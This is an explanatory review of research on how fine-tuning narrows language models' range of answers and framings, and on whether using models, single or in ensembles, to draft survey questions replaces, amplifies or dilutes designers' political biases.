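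The Think line lost 78 percent of its diversity on PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes many on values and contested topics. The loss was one of the steepest in the study. Karouzos and colleagues attribute it to the two source models, which could not supply the range of perspectives such questions need.

The main measure may place an answer for a policy close to an answer against it, because the two can share most of their vocabulary. The 78 percent figure therefore does not show how many viewpoints were lost. Karouzos and colleagues also used a program that checks whether two texts contradict each other. On PRISM, the Think model's responses still contradicted each other more than they agreed, while the Instruct model's no longer did. The researchers could not tell whether the contradictions reflected different stances or just inconsistency.

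Some of the base model's variety also came from wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from real narrowing among the correct ones. Real narrowing made up 83 percent of the lost variety on a test of following instructions, but less than 10 percent on one coding test. They couldn't make this distinction for PRISM, which has no correct answers, although an AI judge preferred the final models' responses to the base model's more than 80 percent of the time.

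The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of their diversity, but they solved only 50 to 61 percent of a set of school mathematics problems on the first try, compared with 93 percent for the Think model. Turning off the Think model's step-by-step reasoning made its answers less accurate on the checkable tasks and no more varied overall, so a designer can't recover the lost range by switching a reasoning model to direct answers.

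### Did the base model already converge?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that fine-tuning brings out preferences the base model already has, rather than creating stock answers. They collected 50 responses from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. The responses were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages made them only slightly more similar. Nearly the same requests had the most uniform answers after supervised fine-tuning and at the end of training.

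The researchers then fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 1,000 examples. Thirty of these showed how to write a metaphor, but none concerned the five topics they later tested: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The tuned model still tended to use one particular image for most of the topics, such as a river for time. The examples had not supplied these images, so the images must have come from the base model.

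Next, the researchers added one metaphor on each topic to the training examples. Its share rose to between 48 and 92 percent when it was already the model's most common metaphor, but stayed between 1 and 12 percent when it was the sixth most common. The model did not adopt food metaphors, such as "time is a sandwich", at all.

Prompts alone could produce the same convergence in base models. When three base models completed a plain sentence about time, their images varied. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", Llama compared time to a river in 87 percent of its completions, and Olmo compared it to a thief in 85 percent. The range of a base model's answers therefore depends on the prompt, and fine-tuning may fix the model in the narrow, assistant-like range.

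Fortier and colleagues overgeneralize when they conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. In their experiment, five to seven copies of the unlikely metaphor for time were enough to make the model use it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a common pattern in one model's fiction, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

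Metaphors are also a special case. Writers have called time a river or a thief for centuries, so a base model has an obvious default. The study did not test value questions, many of which have several well-known framings. Its results do suggest that a designer who switches to a base model for variety should not prompt it as a helpful assistant.

### Too narrow compared with what?

Karouzos and colleagues compared tuned models with their base model, and Fortier and colleagues compared one prompt or training stage with another. Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people. They measured how often two independent answers to the same question coincide:

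$$C = \sum_a q(a)^2, \qquad R = \frac{C_{\text{model}}}{C_{\text{people}}}$$

Here *q(a)* is the share of answers that are *a*. The model's answers are less varied than people's when *R* is above 1 and more varied when it is below 1. If people split 60/40 and a model splits 98/2, two randomly chosen answers match with probability 0.52 for people and about 0.96 for the model, so *R* is about 1.85.

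Four small tuned models answered questions from the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked the model to answer as a member of it. Three of the models gave answers that were too narrow on all three surveys, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was closest to the human level.

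When the same models wrote computer programs, both Qwen models produced more varied solutions than human programmers did, while both Gemma models produced less varied ones. So tuning does not always make a model less varied than people. The Qwen result is weaker evidence against narrowing on value questions, because the clear cases of excess variety came from programming, and three of the four models were too narrow in the opinion surveys.

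These findings can all be true. A base model can be more varied than people, so a tuned model could lose much of its variety and still match them. A base model can also converge under one prompt and not under another. To settle how much each stage contributes, researchers would need to follow one model through all its stages on the same value questions, prompting the base model both plainly and as an assistant, and repeating the fine-tuning with data from few and from many sources. They would also need framings written by a broad sample of people, and a measure that counts the considerations raised as well as text similarity. If the base model prompted as an assistant were already as narrow as the finished model, Fortier and colleagues' explanation would hold for value questions too. If it stayed broad and the range fell only after fine-tuning on few sources, the training data would be the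 better explanation.

### Splitting the penalty in two

Slocum and colleagues propose a training method called Soft Preference Learning. It exploits the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs, which become visible when the penalty is written as two terms:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \beta\,H(\pi) + \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln \pi_0(y)$$

The first term is the entropy of the tuned model's answers and rewards variety. The second, the cross-entropy term, rewards answers that the starting model would have given. In ordinary training both have the same weight. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy term its own weight, *α*, and the odds become

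$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The table shows how often a fully tuned model gives answer *A* when 60 percent of judges prefer it.

| Training | Starting model 50/50 | Starting model 90/10 in favour of *A* |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, β = 0.1 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Ordinary, β = 1 | 60% | 93% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 88% | 96% |
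| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 60% | 65% |

With *α* = 1, the model roughly reproduces the judges' split even if the starting model was unbalanced, whereas a heavier ordinary penalty does so only if the starting model was balanced.

The usual way to get more variety from a finished model is to raise its temperature, a setting that makes each successive word more random, but high temperatures soon produce gibberish. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the probabilities of whole texts, so the best texts remain the most likely. Slocum and colleagues tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. It gave a better trade-off than ordinary DPO with a raised temperature on all nine, and still did better on six when DPO used more refined ways of choosing words.

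In one test of political opinions, each model wrote 32 responses to each of 60 Political Compass statements, and an OpenAI model scored how much each response agreed with the statement. Soft Preference Learning produced about as wide a spread of agreement as DPO at a high temperature, with more coherent text. The test showed more variety in stance but did not measure whether the stances matched the public's.

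The method makes models somewhat less reliable. On easy school mathematics problems, DPO got 34 percent of single attempts right, and a mild setting of Soft Preference Learning got 24 percent. Variety helped only on hard problems with many attempts, where DPO solved 49 percent and Soft Preference Learning solved 58 percent given 128 tries at each problem. A designer who asks for many questions and discards the bad ones is in a similar position to someone with many tries, since a few bad questions matter less than missing a framing.

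Slocum and colleagues got the best results from settings between ordinary training and full proportionality, because quality fell as variety rose. Even full proportionality would only match the judges' preferences, so if most judges prefer left-leaning framings, most of the output will still lean left, though other framings will also appear.

### Rewarding several viewpoints in one answer

Developers can train a model to put several viewpoints into each answer instead of making repeated answers more varied. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) did this with small open models in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. The title refers to the Overton window, the range of views a society finds acceptable at a given time.

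Their training data pairs everyday situations with lists of at least five viewpoints. The model writes a list of viewpoints and then a summary, and its reward depends mainly on two things:

- Coverage is the share of the reference viewpoints that the answer matches. Each listed viewpoint can match only one reference, so a vague statement can't count several times.
- Uniqueness is the share of the listed viewpoints that remain after near-duplicates are merged.

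If an answer lists six viewpoints, two of them nearly the same, and matches four of the eight reference viewpoints, its coverage is 0.5 and its uniqueness is 5/6. An answer can earn up to 1.5 points for coverage and up to 0.3 for uniqueness, plus a small bonus for the right format.

The training raised the main score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 21.0 to 47.2. The score is the average probability, in percent, that an answer expresses a given reference viewpoint, as judged by another program. Without this training, the model scored 27.3 when told to give several viewpoints. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with the same instruction.

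The comparison with GPT-5.4 favours the trained Qwen model, because the test used the same kind of reference viewpoints as the training. On OP-Bench, an outside benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the trained Qwen model (0.441 to 0.428), which still scored much higher than the untrained version with an instruction (0.337). On the benchmark's political questions alone, a trained Llama model with only 3 billion parameters scored 0.387 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.376.

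The results depended on the balance between the two rewards. When Fu and colleagues removed the uniqueness reward in training a smaller Qwen model, its answers grew longer and contained more near-duplicates, perhaps because padding was an easy way to gain coverage. When they weighted both rewards equally, almost no duplicates remained, but the coverage score on the easiest test fell from 54.6 to 43.7. A model can avoid duplicates by leaving out real viewpoints that resemble each other.

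The reference viewpoints also limit the training. A language model wrote them and people then reviewed them, so the training can teach a model to cover the viewpoints on that list but not those missing from it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may favour the values of majority groups.

An answer that gives several viewpoints still has to be turned into survey questions. A designer could have the model list the viewpoints on a topic and then write one question for each. The set would then include every listed viewpoint once, whichever one the model usually expresses.

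### Training on many people's answers

Supervised fine-tuning can widen a model's range if the examples are varied. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on real survey answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model came within 10 percent of human variety on every survey, measured by the median ratio.

Fine-tuning on small amounts of data sometimes moved the ratio further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B began near that level, but after a little fine-tuning its ratio on the General Social Survey rose to 2.22 before coming down again. The ratio also measures only spread, so a model that splits 40/60 where people split 60/40 gets a perfect ratio of 1, even though most of its answers are on the opposite side.

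Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, applied the idea to a much wider range of tasks. They gathered material from more than 40 sources for over 90 tasks with many valid answers, such as predicting different people's opinions, writing poems in a given form or drawing random numbers. Each training example begins with a description of the task, followed by many answers in random order. Training scores the model only on how much probability it gives to the answers. For the first answer, the model has only the description to go on, so it scores best by spreading its probability over the possible answers according to how likely each one is. For later answers, it can adjust those probabilities based on the earlier ones.

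They started from base models from three families and compared the results with each developer's own tuned version. In the table, the middle columns show how many valid and distinct outputs a model gave in 100 tries, averaged over 22 tasks. The last three columns show the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's answers and people's answers on GlobalOQA, a set of opinion questions from international surveys. A divergence of 0 is a perfect match.

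| Model family | Distinct valid outputs, developer's version | Distinct valid outputs, Spectrum Tuning | Distance from people, developer's version | Distance from people, base model | Distance from people, Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.2 | 40.5 | 0.270 | 0.094 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | about 5 | 32.2 | 0.274 | 0.088 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.0 | 37.4 | 0.163 | 0.108 | 0.091 |

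The developers' versions gave mostly valid but repetitive outputs. The base models gave varied outputs, but fewer than a fifth were valid when the models were given only a description. More than 60 percent of the outputs from models trained with Spectrum Tuning were valid, and about half of those were distinct.

Sorensen and colleagues removed only exact duplicates when counting distinct outputs, so two wordings of the same idea counted as two outputs. This weakness matters for survey questions. In a separate test with human raters, they used a program to detect answers with the same meaning. On one set of open-ended requests, Spectrum Tuning again gave more usable, distinct answers than the base model or the developer's version of Gemma. On another set, it did about as well as the base model with a few examples in the prompt.

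Many requests in the second set had specific requirements, such as an answer in exactly five words, and the Spectrum-tuned model often ignored them. It was also weaker than the developers' versions on general tasks. Both faults would be a nuisance in survey drafting, where a question needs a fixed length, a neutral introduction and matching answer options. A designer could have a Spectrum-tuned model propose the considerations and an ordinary chatbot turn them into questions. However, the chatbot might bring back its default framing.

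## Would a model's framings replace the designer's biases with its own?

A model's framings would probably replace only some of the designer's biases, because the model also follows the slant of the designer's prompt. The finished questions are likely to contain some of the designer's slant and some of the model's. The model's slant does the most harm when many designers use the same model, because their separate errors no longer cancel out. Experiments with writing assistants suggest that most people wouldn't notice the model's slant. Nobody seems to have compared the survey questions that the same designers write with and without a model, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

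### Replacement, amplification and dilution

A model replaces designers' biases if they all end up with the model's lean, whatever their own was. It amplifies the biases if left-leaning designers end up with questions further to the left and right-leaning designers with questions further to the right. It dilutes them if both groups end up closer to the middle. One formula covers all three cases:

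$$f = m + k\,d$$

Here *d* is the lean of the questions a designer would write alone, measured by how many percentage points it shifts the pooled result, and *f* is the lean of the questions the same designer produces with a model. The model adds a lean of *m* for every designer, and *k* is the proportion of the designer's own bias that remains. The table applies the formula to two invented designers.

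| Outcome | *m* | *k* | Designer who leans 4 points left | Designer who leans 4 points right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 3 left | 0 | 3 left | 3 left |
| Amplification | 0 | 1.5 | 6 left | 6 right |
| Dilution | 0 | 0.5 | 2 left | 2 right |
| Dilution plus the model's own lean | 3 left | 0.5 | 5 left | 1 left |

In the last row, the left-leaning designer's bias grows from 4 points to 5. A researcher who tested only left-leaning designers might call this amplification, although the model has halved each designer's bias and added its own. A researcher would need designers from both sides to tell the outcomes apart. Each designer would write one set of questions alone and another with the model, and random groups of the public would answer them. The researcher could then estimate *m* and *k* by comparing the two sets across many designers.

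### How slanted are the questions people write?

Kaufman (2018), in *An Automated Method to Estimate Survey Question Bias*, measured partisan wording in US survey questions. The abstract refers to almost a million questions from 1997 to 2017, and the main analysis covers 430,929 unique ones from 2,109 organisations. Kaufman assumes that no political question is neutral, so the method estimates only how biased one question is relative to another. It treats a person's answer as the sum of three parts:

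$$y = \theta + \beta_q + \varepsilon$$

The first part is the person's own preference, the second is the bias of question *q*, and the third is random error. In a split sample, the difference between two versions' average answers therefore estimates the difference in their bias. But telling even five versions apart this way can take several thousand respondents.

Kaufman therefore estimated bias from the words alone. The raw material was more than 8 million speeches and press releases by members of Congress, each labelled with its author's position on a liberal–conservative scale based on votes. A word's score depends on who uses it. Suppose Democrats say "undocumented" 30 times per 10,000 words and Republicans 10 times. A text containing the word then has a 75 percent chance of coming from a Democrat. If Democrats count as −1 and Republicans as +1, the word scores

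$$0.75 \times (-1) + 0.25 \times (+1) = -0.5$$

A question's score is the weighted average of its words' scores, stretched so that questions vary as much as the texts from Congress do. A question about a legal way for undocumented immigrants to become citizens scored −0.214, which is strongly liberal. The published scores for its terms almost cancel out when added together, so its score depends heavily on the weighting and stretching. Kaufman warns against relying on the score of any single question.

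The method identified the party of a member of Congress from a year's texts 86 percent of the time. Kaufman also tested it on 11 questions about gun control, medical marijuana and refugees, which differed mainly in their introductions. About 1,000 people answered one question on each topic, and 12 political scientists and opinion researchers ranked the questions from most liberal to most conservative. The method's ranking correlated with the public's answers at 0.69 and the experts' ranking at −0.16. On marijuana and on refugees, though, the method put only two of the four questions in the right place.

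The experts' failure to predict the effects of framings matters more for designers who trust their own judgement. The experts' rankings barely agreed with each other. On average, they expected an introduction about averting a humanitarian crisis to produce the most liberal answers on refugees, but it produced the most conservative ones. If experts can't predict which way a framing pushes people, they may also have trouble spotting a slant in a model's framings.

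Across the whole collection, Fox News and Reuters asked the most conservative questions, and Yale, Harvard and the health organisation Kaiser asked the most liberal. The Associated Press, Harris and Pew were closest to the average. The wording tended to be conservative in questions on abortion and immigration, and liberal in questions on health care and education.

Questions from six large news organisations, including CNN and the *New York Times*, stayed close to their 1994 average overall. But all six worded their questions about Barack Obama in steadily more conservative terms during his presidency, a shift of about 0.25 on Kaufman's scale. Changes in how politicians used the words explain less than a fifth of that shift. Part of the later rise came from the term "Obamacare", which scored +0.52, while "Obama" alone was nearly neutral.

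Human designers therefore have some biases that differ between organisations and others that they share. Comparing several polls partly cancels out the biases that differ, but not the shared ones. Kaufman's scores measure which party uses the words, not how people answer, so they can't show how many points either kind of bias added to the results. They also miss the bias in a question that uses neutral words but leaves out an important consideration.

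### What if the prompt is already slanted?

Designers have to describe a topic before a model can write about it, and the description may favour one side. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested how such wording affects models' answers. Their POLI-SHIFT experiment covered ten contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They used seven models whose weights anyone can download and three closed commercial ones.

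In one part, the researchers kept the question but changed its politically contested terms. They asked about British military help for "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion" in one version, and replaced these phrases with "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation" in the other. In another part, they built opposing premises into the prompts, asking in one how immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and in another how immigration lowers wages and takes American jobs.

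The ten models answered on a five-point scale and also in texts of up to 50 words. Three of the models then scored the texts on the same scale. The table shows how much the answers differed between the two sides' wordings. In a reversal, changing the terms moved an answer across the neutral midpoint.

| Models | Gap from contested terms | Gap from loaded premises | Pairs reversed by contested terms |
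|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 0.88 points | 1.22 points | 16.9% |
| Three closed models | 0.41 points | 0.94 points | 4.2% |
| All ten | 0.74 points | 1.14 points | about 13% |

Every model's answers moved toward the side whose language the prompt used, but the closed models varied a lot. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reversed its answer in 20.9 percent of pairs, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9 percent. Contested terms produced a gap of 1.10 points on Gaza and 1.01 on gun control, but only 0.28 on immigration.

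The figure for premises is an imperfect measure because the models rated each claim separately in the multiple-choice version, and a model can agree without contradiction that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive and that immigration lowers some wages. Such agreement with both sides' claims accounts for 38 percent of the multiple-choice gap among the open-weight models and 16 percent among the closed ones. The contested terms are a cleaner test, although "unprovoked invasion" also contains a claim that "special military operation" does not.

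These results show that models pass on a slant in the prompt, so *k* is above zero. The experiment could not show amplification, where the output is more slanted than the prompt, because it did not measure the prompt's slant. It also tested models' answers to questions, not questions that models write. If slant carries over to written questions in the same way, a designer who asks for questions about "the Kiev regime" will get a different set from one who asks about "the Ukrainian government", even if both ask for neutral questions.

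A model can also spread a designer's bias without making any single question more biased. A designer who writes by hand may use a loaded term in one question and avoid it in the next, but if the designer puts the term in a model's prompt, it can influence every question the model writes. The answers may then vary little between wordings, and the designer could mistake this for evidence that the result does not depend on framing.

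Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also compared the answers with a baseline of questions from national election surveys. Wording from the side they labelled "pro" moved answers by 0.74 points on average, while wording from the opposite side moved them by only 0.23 points the other way. The "pro" side was broadly the liberal one, since answers also moved toward it when the prompt described the user as a liberal. If equal numbers of designers used each side's wording, their effects would not cancel out. The average answer would still be

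$$\frac{0.74 - 0.23}{2} \approx 0.26$$

points closer to the "pro" side than the baseline. This looks like a mixture of the designers' slants and a lean that the model adds for everyone. However, the baseline questions differed from the test questions in content, and one side's wording may simply have been stronger, so the 0.26 is only a rough indication.

### Does a model soften a writer's position?

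The clearest evidence of dilution comes from a study of essays. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini. Heavy use of the model was associated with a nearly 70 percent increase in essays that took no side. Heavy users also reported that their essays were less creative and sounded less like them.

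The people in the model group chose how much to use it, and those without a firm opinion may have been the ones who let it write most of the essay. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the model made them neutral, though the result fits the tendency to hedge that IssueBench found.

*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that news was better received across party lines after a model removed its slanted language. But when OpenAI's o3-mini simulated the readers, the effects on simulated conservatives were substantially larger than on real ones. A designer who used simulated respondents to check whether a model had removed the slant would probably overestimate the model's success.

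Dilution is also a problem in a set of framings. An essay can be balanced by weighing both sides, but a set of fifty cautious questions may contain no strong statement of any viewpoint. Like the economy-only set in the earlier example, it could have almost no slant and still fail to show how far opinion moves when people consider a particular concern.

In a second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues found signs of replacement. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, along with experts' comments on each draft and the students' own revisions. They gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from revising the essay generally to correcting only its grammar.

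The researchers then mapped all the texts by meaning. The students' revisions moved their essays a little, in many different directions. The models' revisions moved the essays much further and mostly in the same direction, into an area of the map that contained no human-written essays. This happened with all three models, and even when they were told to change as little as possible.

The map mixes style with content, so a common direction does not necessarily mean a common opinion. But some of the edits changed the argument. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku added that this was true only until the country could introduce the cars efficiently enough to reap their benefits. So a designer who writes questions by hand and uses a model only to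 polish them could still end up with a different framing.

### What happens when many designers share one model?

Suppose 25 cities consult their residents on the same proposed rule. Each city's designer writes the questions alone, and the slant of those questions moves the result away from what a balanced set would give. The errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so some favour the rule and others count against it. The error in the average of all 25 results has a standard deviation of

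$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{25}} = 1 \text{ point}$$

Now suppose that all 25 designers use the same model, which replaces their biases with its own lean of 3 points. Every city's result is off by 3 points in the same direction, and so is the average. Adding more cities or respondents would not reduce this error.

Each designer still has a good reason to switch, because a 3-point error is smaller than a typical error of 5 points. But when someone averages the results from three or more cities, the average is more accurate if the designers work alone. If they all switched, the cities' results would also be much closer together, which could make the wrong answer look well established.

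An obvious objection is that human designers share biases too. They often have similar training, read the same news and copy each other's questions, and Kaufman found that six news organisations drifted the same way on Obama. If designers share a lean of *s* points and also make independent errors with a standard deviation of *σ*, the typical error in the average of *n* consultations is

$$\sqrt{s^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

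The table uses independent errors of 5 points throughout and ignores any random errors in the model's questions.

| Consultations | Designers with no shared lean | Designers who share a 2-point lean | One model with a 3-point lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 25 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

The objection is correct but incomplete. If the designers' shared lean were more than about 2.8 points, even 25 of them would do worse than the model. Whether a common model makes things better or worse therefore depends on which shared lean is larger, and nobody has measured both in the same units. Running Kaufman's method on a few thousand model-written questions would at least allow a comparison of wording.

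Human errors are probably still less uniform than a model's. Fox News and Kaiser lean in different directions, so a reader can compare their polls and see how much the answers depend on who is asking. If both drafted their questions with the same model, much of that contrast could disappear. Using different models might not restore it, since the ten models in IssueBench had very similar tendencies.

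### Would the designer notice?

Designers can correct a model's slant only if they notice it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether people notice a biased writing assistant. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two-thirds had help from GPT-3, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

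People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the model, so they weren't simply accepting its suggestions. The effect was strongest among people who wrote quickly, but it also appeared among those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences.

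Their opinions changed as well. In a survey after the writing task, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. Few noticed the bias. Only 10 percent of those who agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, and only 30 percent of those who disagreed said so. A left-leaning designer may therefore be especially likely to miss a left lean in a model's questions.

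Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with more divisive issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Naaman also worked on the earlier study. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people took part in two experiments. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale. This was true even of people who accepted none of the suggestions, so rejecting a model's wording does not remove its influence. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

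The researchers also tried a warning that the model can make mistakes, like those chatbots already display, but people remained strongly susceptible. A more specific warning about the direction of the slant might work better.

Knowing about a model's bias may not be enough to counter it either. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut the share for education by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut the share for public safety by 6.6 points and raised the share for education by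 5.0.

People who recognised the model's bias were influenced as much as those who did not, while people who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less. The researchers could not assign awareness or knowledge at random, so neither comparison shows cause and effect. On two little-known topics that liberals tend to support, even the neutral version, which had no biased instructions, moved members of both parties in a liberal direction. The researchers suspect that party supporters have no settled position on such obscure issues.

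In all three studies, the researchers deliberately gave the models a strong bias. In the test by Jakesch and colleagues, 86 percent of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side. An ordinary model's bias is usually weaker, so it probably affects a designer less, but it may also be harder to notice. The participants were members of the public. Professional designers might be more careful, though the experts in Kaufman's study give little reason to assume so.

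Writers want some of these changes. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) surveyed 1,501 writers about how AI help can change the impression their text gives. They were most willing to accept changes that made the text seem clearer and more relevant. A designer reviewing a question is likely to look for the same qualities, but a revision can make a question clearer and also change its framing, as GPT-4o's revision of the statement about Congress did.

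Reviewing a model's judgement can also change the reviewer's. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer in about 33 percent of the cases where the system disagreed and in 0.3 percent of the cases where it agreed. Judging faces is very different from judging political questions, but as a precaution, a designer could list the considerations that matter before asking a model for any, and keep the list for comparison. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI.

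### When a model speaks for the respondent

A model could also affect a consultation by representing the people who take part. In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested agents that interview a person about AI policy and then argue for that person's views in a group discussion. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes 5,947 such discussions among agents representing simulated people. Each group of five agents had to divide a budget among four priorities, such as regulating government surveillance and letting people own their data.

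The researchers measured an agent's influence by how close the group's budget came to the one its person wanted:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{4} |p_i - g_i|$$

Here *p* is the percentage the person wanted to give a priority and *g* is the percentage the group gave it. If the person wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group settled on 25 percent for each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

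The five agents in each group ran on different models, which the researchers assigned at random. People represented by Claude Opus 5 got budgets closer to their wishes than people represented by any of the other four models, and people represented by Mistral Large did worst. GPT-5.6 Sol and two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, fell in between and did not differ significantly from each other. Two people with the same views could therefore have unequal influence if different models represented them.

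In a second experiment, which used only Gemini models, the average similarity was 75.0 for a person's own group and 68.8 for other groups that discussed the same topic without that person. Being represented therefore raised similarity by about 6.2 points. The gap between the most and least influential Gemini models was 1.28 points, about a fifth of that. The reported gap between models from different companies was wider.

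The instructions to the agent often mattered more than the choice of Gemini model. Stating the person's preferences in numbers raised the similarity by 2.45 points. Longer messages, a less cooperative manner and speaking later in each round also helped. People who know how to instruct an agent would have an advantage, in addition to any advantage from the model.

These results measure how much influence an agent has, not which way it leans. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which agents with assigned political positions drifted toward the model's own views as a debate went on. In a separate test with open-ended discussions about groups of AI agents, 916 of 1,000 final policies required human approval for some kinds of action. This agreement could reflect a real consensus, but it may also come from the language models, which played the people, represented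 them and wrote the policies.

The researchers then tried the process with 746 real people, whose agents all used the same Gemini model. On a ten-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 when a single AI system wrote the policy after interviewing them. They generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately. But they were judging what the agent said, and a participant who sees only one discussion cannot tell whether another model would have got a better result from the same interview.

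## Does using several models widen the range of framings?

Using several models widens the range of framings, but by much less than one might expect from the number of models. Sixteen texts by sixteen different models can be only slightly more varied than sixteen texts by one model. Using several models also can't cancel out a lean they share. Telling each model which consideration to write about probably helps more than adding models, while letting the models debate can pull them toward one position. Nobody seems to have tested any of this on survey questions, so the evidence comes from studies of metaphors, clinical cases, online comments and simulated debates.

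### What an ensemble has to deliver

An ensemble is a group of models that all do the same task and whose outputs are all used. For example, a designer could ask OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Google's and DeepSeek's models for 25 questions each instead of asking one model for 100. This might widen the range of framings, because one company's model may supply considerations that another's misses. The models' political leans might also cancel out.

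Models' political leans cancel only if they point in different directions. Suppose four models write questions that individually shift the result 4, 3, 3 and 2 points to the left. Together, their questions shift it an average of 3 points to the left, which is worse than using the best model alone. Adding a fifth model that shifts the result 3 points to the right would reduce the average shift to 1.8 points.

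On US issues, most of the tested models lean the same way. Grok is sometimes an exception, but one model has little effect on the average. In the Swedish study, the other five models average +0.83 on a third legal gender, and including Grok's −0.46 lowers that only to +0.62. A designer could give Grok's questions more weight, but would first have to know how far each model leans on the topic in question.

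### How many independent models is an ensemble worth?

Even if models share a lean, averaging can reduce the errors that differ between them. Suppose that, apart from the shared lean, each model's error on a topic has a standard deviation of *σ*, and that any two models' errors have a correlation of *r*. The average of *n* models then has a variance of

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\,r\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right]$$

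With independent errors the variance would be *σ*²/*n*. The *n* models are therefore worth

$$n_{\text{ind}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. Sixteen models with an error correlation of 0.6 are worth 16 / (1 + 15 × 0.6) = 1.6. If each model is typically off by 5 points, the average of all sixteen is still typically off by about 4 points, compared with 1.25 points for sixteen independent models. The shared lean comes on top of this.

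| Error correlation *r* | 4 models | 9 models | 16 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 16.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proves that the upper limit is 1/*r*, so beyond a certain point extra models add almost nothing. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula is exact for the average of raw errors only if all the models' errors are equally variable.

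Researchers have measured how correlated models' errors are on tasks where the models judge or label text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, although independent models would almost never all fail together. Groups of ten human answers to the same kinds of items were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent answers.

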